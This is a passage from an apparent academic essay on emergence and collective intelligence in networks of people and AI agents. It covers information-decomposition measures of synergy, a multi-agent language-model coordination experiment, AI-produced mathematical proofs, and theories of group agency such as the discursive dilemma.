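For example, a system could score 100% on three-digit addition by storing the answers for all 810,000 ordered pairs of numbers, or by storing the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Only the second system has found a compact description of addition. Testing four-digit sums would rule out the three-digit table, but a bigger table would pass that test too, so telling the two methods apart ultimately requires examining how the system works internally. Berti and colleagues suggest three checks: whether a simple circuit in the model tracks the ability, whether altering the circuit changes the behaviour,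 and whether the circuit predicts the behaviour without the remaining details. They say that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue have never been tested in these ways.

A network of people and AI agents starts with a great deal that its members learned before they joined, and usually also with knowledge that someone built into the design of its platform. If the network solves a hard problem, one member may already have known the answer. Formal measures of synergy, the subject of the next section, try to distinguish this case from one in which the answer arose from the members' interaction. A network is easier to examine than a language model in one respect, because its inner mechanism includes the messages between members. A researcher can often read these messages, remove a member or cut a link, and see what happens to the result.

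### Doing more with less

Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator beats any person at arithmetic, but it cannot detect similarities between its functions or adapt one to a new purpose. Adding more calculators gives "more with more", because the system can do more things only by having correspondingly more mechanisms. Emergent intelligence does "more with less" by using coarse-grainings internally to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. Their example is the inverse square law, which says that whatever spreads evenly from a point weakens with the square of the distance. A student who has understood this for gravity has most of what she needs to understand it for sound and electric charge.

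Krakauer and colleagues think the human kind of intelligence is also easy to pass on. Monkeys and people can both learn, by trial and error, pairs of symbols that depend on a hidden context. As they learn, cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, come to represent that context. A person given a verbal explanation can form the same representation within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say that no language model has shown this. That is true if they mean the same kind of internal reorganization, but language models routinely take up new tasks from a few lines of instruction, so the contrast is weaker than they suggest.

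In their view, language models had at best shown emergent capability by 2025, and there was little reason to expect intelligence from them.

### Kilov's reply

*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) argues that most people would fail this standard. Its main evidence comes from experiments on analogy by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in 1980. Participants first read about a general who wanted to take a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force, so he split his army into small groups that arrived from all sides at once. Participants then had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that would also kill healthy tissue at the strength needed to kill the tumour. The answer is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they add up only at the tumour.

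| What the experimenters did | Share who solved the tumour problem |
|---|---|
| Presented the story as part of a memory task, with no hint | 20% (3 of 15) |
| Gave no hint, in another experiment | 35–43% |
| Told participants to use the story as a hint | 100% |
| Gave the hint, in another experiment | 76%, including partial solutions |

In a 1991 study by Laura Novick and Holyoak, college students learned a procedure for working out how many plants to buy for a garden, then tried to solve problems about band members and cookies that needed the same procedure. Even when the experimenters told them exactly which numbers corresponded, only 50–68% succeeded.

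Experts' skills also transfer poorly to unfamiliar tasks. Kilov cites studies in which neurologists diagnosed heart cases poorly, radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and chess experts lost most of their advantage in recalling positions when the pieces were placed at random. Expert bridge players adapted less well than novices to arbitrary rule changes. He concludes that expertise consists mostly of many narrow routines, which look flexible only because the expert has seen so many cases. If that counts as intelligence in people, then an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialized modules with no unifying principles, should count as general intelligence too.

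The consistency argument is a good objection to any definition that makes elegant analogy a condition of intelligence. But the experiments support Krakauer and colleagues more than Kilov allows. A one-sentence hint seems to have raised the success rate from between 20% and 43% to between 76% and 100%. The groups were small and the experiments differed, but a gap that size suggests that most participants could use the analogy and had failed to notice it. They had the kind of compact idea that Krakauer and colleagues admire, and needed only the hint to use it. The garden problem is better evidence for Kilov, because many students could not apply the analogy even though they knew about it.

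His evidence also concerns how people use skills they already have. A neurologist who is poor at cardiology could have trained as a cardiologist, and has probably learned to drive and cook. Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence partly by how quickly someone learns, and a fixed set of modules learns nothing new unless something adds more modules.

Kilov accepts that the inverse square law is a real case of emergent intelligence, but suspects that scientists who find several such principles may just be lucky. He says that if ten thousand people each flip a coin twenty times, about ten will get fifteen or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which helps his case. But a principle found by luck is no less compact or useful.

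### The proofs of autumn 2026

Long-open mathematical problems are a good test of both views, because nobody had a solution that a model could have memorized. At most, its training text contained the techniques. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a batch of new results, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the batch covers 372 of about 4,000 open problems that the company had posed. It includes full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

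These numbers only partly support the theory Kilov favours, that creative success comes from producing many partly blind attempts and keeping the few that work. The model succeeded at least partly on about 9% of its problems. Leech and colleagues put the average cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, OpenAI tried about eleven problems and spent roughly $1,000 to $11,000 for each one that yielded a result. But the attempts can't have been very blind, because random strings of mathematics would never have settled 9% of a list of problems that had defeated specialists.

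The most important result in the batch, the October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, fits Kilov's picture less well. The hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, have real part ½. The proof shows that none has a real part above ⅞. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, contrary to what mathematicians had expected, and worked by finding hidden connections between old ones. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and Leech and colleagues point to a step that makes two existing methods compatible. A proof that consists largely of connecting known methods is a poor match for isolated islands of skill and much closer to what Krakauer and colleagues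 thought distinguished a mathematician from a pile of calculators. Human experts were also able to unpack the proof within two weeks.

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, on November 20, looked like the opposite case, a very clear example of "more with more". The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and released no readable paper. The mathematician Terence Tao listed the proof last when he ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, from a very early look, the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on two large areas of mathematics, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

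That picture changed five days later, on November 25, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that it passed every check the next day. Deleting unused code could not have shortened the proof this much. Volunteers had already tried that but could remove only about 8%, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. They also found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the original, and that most of the rest built theory that Lean's library lacked. Even that 6.6% is more than a million lines, about fifteen times the length of the whole new version. So most of the original length came from how Alpöge and Claude had first written the proof, and very little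 from the mathematics.

Short code is not the same as a compact idea that one person can explain to another. Michael Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long by November 22 and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for understanding and lose value as a proxy when they come without it. Krakauer and colleagues would probably agree, since they treat understanding as the essence of intelligence and capability as incidental to it.

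Their own criteria also leave open whether the models meet the full standard for emergent intelligence. For a trained system, those criteria require evidence about the internal mechanism, and a proof is only an output. Nobody has shown which internal variables the models used to find these proofs. The proofs do show generalization well beyond anything a model could have looked up, which makes the comparison with calculators hard to maintain.

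It is also unclear how much credit the model deserves for the Riemann proof. Alpöge chose the starting point, an analogy with an older argument that settles the same question in a simpler setting, and Claude then went far beyond what he could follow at the time. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which needed a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (writing as Persiflage, 2026) suspects that Alpöge's success reflects both skill in directing AI and access to better models and more computing power, but does not know how much each contributed. If the proof shows intelligence in the demanding sense, some of that intelligence may belong to Alpöge and Claude as a pair.

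### What this means for a network of specialists

In Kilov's view, a network of narrow experts becomes a general intelligence once it covers enough tasks, even if the experts have no common understanding. (The patchwork AGI hypothesis, which a later section examines, relies on a similar idea.) In the view of Krakauer and colleagues, covering many tasks gives such a network only capability. To be intelligent, it would also need compact ideas that its members share and reuse on new problems.

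Theorems already serve this purpose in mathematics. A mathematician can use a theorem knowing only its statement and not its proof, however long, so the statement is a kind of coarse-graining. Leech and colleagues found this sort of reuse within the October release, where four other papers cite the new result on the zeta function, and a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new theorems. A network whose members exchanged results in this form could do more with less, even if each member were narrow.

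The autumn's proofs are weak evidence that networks do this, though, because most of them did not come from networks. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said it got most of its October results by giving one prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues calculate that the average computing budget rules out the 10,000-agent swarms of earlier work. One broad model had both halves of a connection and could join them. In a network, different members may hold the two halves, and somebody has to notice that they belong together.

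In the fortress experiment, participants were given both a problem and its solution within a few minutes, but most missed the connection until someone pointed it out. Two specialists who never exchange a message would be even less likely to make it. A researcher could adapt the experiment to a network by giving the problem to one agent and the fortress story to another, then counting how often they solve it with and without a hint about whom to ask. A much higher success rate with the hint would mean that the network has the knowledge but lacks a way of bringing it together. Kilov could fairly reply that individual people also do much better with a hint.

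## Measuring whether a whole carries more than its parts

People usually call a network more than the sum of its parts when it finds an answer that none of its members had alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want researchers to back such claims with measurements. By their criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about the outcome that none of them carries alone. Unlike the sudden jumps in language models' abilities, this criterion does not depend on how researchers score the answers, but it does depend on several other choices.

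### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. An accurate report of the toss carries 1 bit about it, and a report of another coin's toss carries none. A report that is wrong one time in ten carries only about 0.53 bits, because the listener can't tell which reports are wrong. In symbols, I(X; Y) is the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X.

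Two sources together carry some amount I(X₁, X₂; Y) about a target Y, but this one number does not show which source contributed what. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split it into four amounts, a method known as partial information decomposition:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Red is redundant information, which each source carries on its own. Un₁ and Un₂ are unique information, which only one of the two sources carries. Syn is synergistic information, which is available only from both sources together. The first source alone carries Red + Un₁, and the second alone carries Red + Un₂.

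That makes three equations with four unknowns, so the method needs one more rule. A common choice is the minimum rule:

Red = the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y)

Two sources cannot share more information than the less informative one contains. Under this rule, synergy is the information the pair carries beyond what the more informative source carries alone.

Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and that Y = X₁ XOR X₂, so Y is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. Someone who knows only that X₁ is 0 can infer that Y equals X₂, but X₂ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. X₁ alone therefore carries 0 bits about Y, as does X₂ alone, while the pair determines Y and carries 1 bit. Redundancy is the smaller of the two individual amounts, which is 0, and neither bit carries unique information, so the whole bit is synergy.

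If X₁ and X₂ are instead two copies of Y, each carries 1 bit about Y, and so does the pair. The minimum rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, so the other three terms are zero.

If one source fails, the remaining XOR bit is useless on its own, while the copies lose nothing. Riedl and Rosas generalize this into a trade-off in which synergy gets more out of a given number of parts and redundancy protects against failure. They also conclude that cloned or perfectly synchronized parts can only be redundant. AI agents that share a base model can still be synergistic, provided they have seen different things or respond differently. The two XOR bits are likewise the same kind of thing and differ only in their current values.

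The minimum rule fails in a third case. Two people each know a different digit of a safe's two-digit binary code. Each has 1 bit of information and together they have 2, all of it unique. But because the smaller of their individual amounts is 1 bit, the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy and hence 1 bit of synergy, when there is neither.

| Case | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | What the information is | What the minimum rule reports |
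|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit of synergy | The same |
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit of redundancy | The same |
| Half a code each | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 unique bit each | 1 bit of redundancy, 1 of synergy |

The error comes from treating equal amounts of information as the same information, two things that *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) distinguishes. Williams and Beer's more refined rule takes the smaller amount for each possible value of Y and then averages, but it also fails on the safe, as *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) records. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) offers a measure that distinguishes redundant from unique information in such cases. But no measure has every property people want. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape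 of partial information decomposition*, review the many proposals and find that some of the desired properties are incompatible and that nothing singles out one proposal as correct.

### Three tests for emergence

Researchers look for emergence over time by treating the present states of a system's parts as the sources and the system's future as the target. Riedl and Rosas describe three tests of this kind.

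**Emergence capacity** measures how much synergistic information the present states of two parts provide about their joint state one step later. Researchers usually report the median over all pairs. They don't have to decide beforehand which large-scale behaviour matters, but the test can detect only synergy between two parts.

**The unique-information criterion** comes from *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020). It applies to a candidate macro variable V, such as a group's total error, that follows from the states of the parts and so adds no information for someone who knows all of them. V is emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no part carries separately. This is the most rigorous of the tests. It is also the hardest to carry out, because it requires the full joint statistics of all the parts.

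**The practical score** needs much less data. It is the information that V carries about its own future, minus the sum of what each part carries about it:

Ψ(V) = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)]

A positive score counts as emergence. Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with a conserved parity. In the two-bit case, V records whether the bits match. Both bits change at random at every step, except that a matching pair is always followed by a matching pair and a mismatched pair by a mismatched one. V's current value therefore predicts its next value perfectly, which is worth 1 bit of information. Either bit alone doesn't help predict whether the next pair will match, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. The score is the same for ten bits or a thousand if V records whether the number of 1s is even. This is not strong emergence, since anyone who can see all the bits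 can work out the parity.

They also tried the score on the Game of Life. They aimed two patterns, such as gliders, at each other on a board of 15 by 15 cells and ran the rule for 1,000 steps. They defined V as the kinds of pattern on the board. The kinds present at the start carried 0.99 bits of information about the kinds present at the end. The score was +0.58, so the 225 cells, taken one at a time, added up to only about 0.41 bits.

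Another system consists of two identical bits that never change, both 0 in half of all runs and both 1 in the other half. If V is their common value, V carries 1 bit about its own future, but each part carries that same bit, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With ten identical bits it would be −9. These systems have no synergy, so they should fail the test, but redundancy can also hide synergy in a system that has both. If the parity pair is combined with the identical pair, and V records the parity of one and the common value of the other, V carries 2 bits about its own future, the four parts carry 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the score is 0. A third identical bit lowers the score to −1, even though the parity is still conserved. A negative score is therefore inconclusive.

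Redundancy lowers the score in real data too. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) analysed films of six schools of ten sweetfish, using each school's centre as V. The average score was −0.01, although the fish visibly move as a group. Their paths are so similar that the score subtracts the same information ten times. When Sas and colleagues added back the information that all ten fish share, the score rose to 0.98. For simulated birds circling in a rigid flock, the same correction raised the score from −1.39 to 0.66. These corrected scores are upper estimates, because the correction uses the minimum rule, which gives the largest redundancy of any accepted measure. Under further corrections, the rigid flock scored higher than a more lifelike one, which Sas and colleagues had not expected.

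Positive scores can also mislead. Suppose two coins are tossed and sealed in separate boxes, and V records whether they match. V never changes, so it carries 1 bit about its own future, and neither coin alone carries any information about V. The score is +1, the same as for the conserved parity, although the coins have nothing to do with each other. A more ordinary choice of V, the number of heads, also gives a positive score, 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +0.5. A group's total can therefore look emergent merely because each member tends to keep doing what it was doing.

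The match between the coins is emergent by the definition that Rosas and colleagues use, because it persists and cannot be seen in any single part. The unity claim, that a network works as one system, therefore also needs evidence that the members affect one another. Riedl and Rosas advise comparing every score with scores from shuffled data, and intervening before drawing causal conclusions. They cite a study in which disabling the most synergistic components of a language model harmed its performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did.

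### Hoel's alternative

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two colleagues introduced a theory of emergence based on causes rather than parts. It compares the effective information in a detailed description of a system with that in a summary of it. Effective information is how much information the system's current state carries about its next state when the system is set to each possible state equally often. Under this theory, a system is causally emergent if the summary has more effective information than the detailed description.

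For example, a machine has four states. From A, B or C it jumps at random to A, B or C, and from D it always stays at D. The detailed description has about 0.81 bits of effective information. If we merge A, B and C into one state, we get a machine with two states that never change, which has 1 bit. The summary gains 0.19 bits by leaving out the noise. (*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) has an example with a gain of 0.45 bits.)

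The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that ordinary mutual information shows no such gain. In the example, the merged state stands for three of the four original states. If we count it as three times as likely as D, the summary has 0.81 bits, the same as the details. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) replies that mutual information is not traditionally a measure of causation. This reply is reasonable, since a switch has the same power over a light bulb however rarely anyone uses it. But the gain then depends on which possibilities the theory treats as equally likely.

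In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepts that the original theory relied too heavily on this assumption and missed some cases. It missed the conserved parity of two bits, for example, because the details and the summary both have exactly 1 bit of effective information. The revised theory scores how reliably causes and effects determine each other on a scale from 0 to 1. The details score 0.5 and the parity scores 1. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports that other later work also requires the summary to predict the details to a set accuracy.

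For networks of people and AI agents, the more serious objection is practical. Rosas and colleagues point out that effective information requires knowing exactly how a system would behave in every state, including states it never enters. Nobody could find that out for a company, let alone for the internet. Hoel objects that mutual information depends on how much the system's states happened to vary during observation. Both objections are correct, and together they make a good case for experiments.

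### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied emergence capacity and the practical score to groups of ten language-model agents. The agents played a guessing game that Goldstone and colleagues had devised for people. In every round, each agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents were told only whether the total was too high or too low. They were not shown each other's guesses or told the size of the group.

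The game is hard for agents that think alike. If all ten always make the same guess, their total can only be a multiple of ten. With a target of 137, the total is too low if everyone guesses 13 and too high if everyone guesses 14, so the group swings back and forth. The group would win if seven agents chose 14 and the other three stayed at 13, but the agents have no way of arranging this. In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of three to fifteen, each additional member cut the odds of success by about 8%.

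The main experiment used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** the agents got the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the range that remained.
- **Persona:** each agent also got a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who is fond of classical music.
- **Theory of mind:** the agents got personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement it. (Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to reason about what others think.)

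Riedl defined each part as the difference between an agent's guess and an equal share of the target. The macro variable was the group's total error. He sorted both into only two levels because the games were short and finer categories would have been nearly empty.

The main control compared each group's scores with those of shuffled versions of the same game. One shuffle exchanged guesses among the agents within a round, which destroys stable roles. Another rearranged the rounds in blocks of two, which destroys coordination over longer stretches. Riedl also removed steady trends over time. In a separate check, he subtracted the behavior of simulated agents that kept halving the range without coordinating.

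On the practical score, groups in all three conditions scored slightly above the shuffled games, with a median excess of 0.07 bits after trends were removed. Only 3.5% of groups were individually significant, below the roughly 5% expected by chance. The pooled result was still highly significant, so the evidence consists of small shifts across hundreds of groups rather than a few striking cases. The results for emergence capacity were clearer. It was individually significant in 37% of the plain groups, 44% of the persona groups and 18% of the theory-of-mind groups.

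The instruction to think about others mainly produced alignment and did not produce the most synergy. In the theory-of-mind groups, the guesses of any three agents carried information about the group's next error, while in the other two conditions they carried almost none. Adding a third agent to the best pair provided no further information, so the information was mostly shared. The theory-of-mind agents also differed more consistently from one another, with some regularly guessing higher or lower than the rest.

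Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl then tested whether synergy and redundancy predicted which groups won. A group that wins stops playing and has less time to develop any pattern, so he measured both quantities over the first ten rounds only, and used statistical weights to allow for the 23% of groups that had finished by then. Neither predicted success alone, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). More redundancy raised the benefit of synergy, measured in odds of success, by about 27%, and more synergy did the same for the benefit of redundancy.

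Riedl interprets redundancy as a sign of agreement on the goal and synergy as a sign of complementary contributions. This fits the game well, because with a target of 137, all ten agents need to settle around 13 or 14 and then split between the two numbers.

The result is plausible but fragile. Riedl assigned the prompts at random but could not assign synergy, so something else may have produced both the pattern and the groups' success. A separate analysis tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt helped groups win by increasing synergy, and the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

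The evidence for synergy also depends on the controls. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels and removed trends, emergence capacity was significant in the plain and persona groups but not in the theory-of-mind groups (p = 0.99). When he used the range-halving agents as the baseline instead, it was significant only in the theory-of-mind groups (p = 0.025). He prefers this stricter baseline, with good reason, but a finding that reverses when the baseline changes is not settled. He also calls the minimum rule conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. The two-source equation implies the opposite, since each extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy when the measured totals stay the same.

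Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, which won the following shares of their games:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas seem to have helped, but adding the theory-of-mind instruction to them lowered success in three of the four models. After feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, the Qwen3 agents would keep rereading the instructions without accounting for the change in the others' guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

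The experiment also does not show that ten agents are better than one, which Riedl did not set out to test. A single agent guessing the total directly could find any number from 0 to 500 within nine guesses by halving the range each time.

### What a score depends on

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure. Each choice can change the result. If we treat the two parity bits as a single part, that part predicts the parity by itself and the synergy disappears. For a network, the parts might be agents, teams or companies. The XOR pair has 1 bit of synergy about whether its bits match, but none about the value of X₁. If a parity survives each step with 90% probability, its score is 0.53 bits one step ahead and less than 0.01 bits ten steps ahead.

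Redundancy measures give different results even for very simple devices. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. For two fair inputs, the minimum rule gives 0.5 bits of synergy, and another measure that Riedl and Rosas describe gives 0.31. Riedl and Rosas propose a fourteen-item checklist for anyone who reports synergy, which includes trying at least one other choice of parts and a second redundancy measure of a different kind. A claim that still holds after these changes deserves more confidence than one based on a single positive score.

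The number of terms in the full decomposition also grows too fast to compute for more than a few sources. Two sources give four terms and three give 18, according to *Multivariate information measures* (2011). Five give 7,579, and six give almost 8 million. Riedl and Rosas regard six or more as intractable, so researchers fall back on pairs or on summary scores, as Riedl did with his ten agents. But pairs can miss synergy entirely. In a system of ten bits with a conserved parity, no pair carries any information about its own future, so emergence capacity is 0 although the practical score is +1. Anyone measuring synergy in a network of millions of people and agents will have to rely on a small sample of its parts or on a macro variable that someone chose.

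Even a perfect measurement of synergy would not establish intelligence. An XOR gate has a full bit of synergy but is only a handful of transistors, and Riedl warns against taking synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition. Synergy is therefore at most a necessary condition for intelligence that emerges from a network. It isn't necessary for the capability claim, because the two people who each know half of the safe's code can open it together but not alone, although there is no synergy in what they know.

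## When a group counts as intelligent, and when as an agent

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) distills many psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This could apply to a person, a program or a network of both, so it is a natural starting point for arguing that a network is intelligent. But it presupposes that the agent has goals, and it is hard to say what a crowd's goals are.

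### Where a crowd's goals come from

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and its environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far, aiming to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads is right 64% of the time and one head only 32%, so an intelligent player would notice the bias and switch to guessing two.

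A thousand people could play this game as a group by voting on each guess and sharing the winnings. A researcher could compare the group's earnings with those of individual players, then repeat the comparison with other games. This would fairly test the capability claim, but the researcher would have chosen the goal, just as Riedl chose the hidden number for his groups of ten agents. So a high score would not show that the crowd pursues anything when nobody is scoring it. Legg and Hutter accept that something without any objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they set this aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would make no practical difference.

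Outside a test, a crowd has no single reward signal. Each member has their own pay, friends and worries, and there are many ways to add these up. Asking the members what they want does not always help either. Suppose Ann prefers plan A to B and B to C, Ben prefers B to C and C to A, and Cal prefers C to A and A to B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is Condorcet's paradox. No reward signal can represent these majority preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) explains that the paradox illustrates a more general result, Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that the problem is not limited to majority voting.

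### A navigation team and a notebook

Sometimes a group's goal is clear because someone assigned it. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes the team that navigates a US Navy ship. Near land, up to ten people work out the ship's position about every three minutes. Two of them stand on opposite sides of the ship and measure the compass bearings of three landmarks. They report the bearings to a recorder, who writes them down and reads them to a plotter, who draws a line on the chart for each one. The ship is somewhere along each line, so two lines are enough to locate it. The third is a check, since it should pass close to the point where the other two cross.

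Hutchins, an anthropologist, treats the whole team as one cognitive system, together with its charts and instruments. If one person fixed the ship's position alone, we would call the observing, remembering and calculating parts of that person's thinking. In the team, these steps happen in different people and on paper, and spoken numbers connect them. This is distributed cognition. Hutchins argues that a group's cognitive properties depend on how it is organized, so that nobody could predict them from knowledge of the members alone. In his simulations of groups of small neural networks, for example, more communication did not always lead to better results. (One way this can happen in any group is that members hear each other's first guesses and settle on one before considering the alternatives.)

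The team is a good case for the unity claim. Someone who knows the bearings and the chart can predict where the plotter will mark the ship, without knowing who is on duty or what they are thinking. That is a coarse-graining of the kind Carroll and Parola require. Hutchins finds that one high-level description of the task fits both modern Western and traditional Micronesian navigation, although the two traditions carry it out very differently. But the navy supplied the team's goal, and a captain who no longer needed the ship's position could dismiss the whole team. So a group can work as one cognitive system without having goals of its own.

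In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers make a similar argument about one person and their tools. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the head but only about 0.3 seconds with a button, and players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a device in the brain did the rotating, we would readily call it part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that the same process is part of the thinking when it happens on a screen.

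Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street, while Inga remembers the address. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. The philosopher Brie Gertler calls this second part of their argument the more contentious.

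A common complaint is that this makes the boundary of a mind too easy to move. If Otto's notebook counts, presumably so does a phone, and perhaps the encyclopedia he reads on it and the strangers who write its articles. Clark and Chalmers consider a related objection, that tools are too easily decoupled from people and that real thinking is whatever someone can do without tools. They reply that the coupling only needs to be reliable, since brains also fail sometimes, as in sleep or after an injury.

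Requiring reliability excludes a calculator that someone borrowed once. But reliability comes in degrees, so Otto's mind would still grow and shrink with the quality of his phone signal. Someone with the opposite intuition could reverse the comparison and conclude that a brain implant for rotating shapes would just be a convenient gadget. The argument is more persuasive as advice about what to study than as proof of where minds end.

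For a network, it matters more that an extended mind always belongs to somebody. Otto's notebook matters because he wants to see the exhibition. If a million people rely on the same online encyclopedia, the argument supports counting a million overlapping minds, but not one large one. To count as a single larger mind, the network would need a goal of its own, or something equivalent, that the encyclopedia helps it pursue.

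### The discursive dilemma

List and Pettit show how a group can come to hold a view of its own. Their best-known example, from an earlier paper (List and Pettit 2002), is a three-judge court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
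|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, yet the majority views contradict one another. If the court votes only on the verdict, it finds the defendant not liable, although a majority supports each of the two grounds, both required for liability. If it votes on the two grounds and draws the conclusion from them, it finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

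A group can even adopt a view that none of its members holds. In another of their examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They have agreed to buy it if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each condition, so if the group decides by majority vote on each condition, it will buy the device.

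List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not limited to majority voting. Their theorem covers every rule for turning members' judgments into group judgments that meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it treats all members alike.
- **Systematicity:** it treats all propositions alike, so the group's judgment on each one depends only on which members accept it.

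No such rule can guarantee that the group will take a position on every question, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from its other judgments.

For three judges, the table above is enough to prove this. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes matters. When only one judge accepts a claim, the other two accept its negation, and the court must accept either the claim or its negation, but not both. So either two votes always beat one, or one always beats two. If two beat one, the court uses majority rule and gets the contradiction in the table. If one beats two, the court also contradicts itself, because it accepts that there was both a valid contract and a breach, which only Judge 3 believes, but denies that there was a valid contract, which two judges believe.

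A group that wants to be consistent in every case therefore has to give something up. It can try to bring its members' views closer together, let one person or a small body settle conflicts, give some questions priority and derive the rest, or leave some questions open. The first option works if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are at one end and all its opponents at the other. Majority voting then always gives the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent.

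The group's view in these examples is only weakly emergent, because it follows from the members' votes and the rule for combining them, but it can differ from what a poll on the same question would show. A spreadsheet applying the same rule would get the same result, so the dilemma alone doesn't make the court an agent. A group looks more like an agent when its earlier judgments constrain later ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the members vote as they like each time, the party may end up with promises it can't keep at the same time. To have a coherent position, it has to remember its earlier decisions and either act on them or revise them.

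### What a group needs to be an agent

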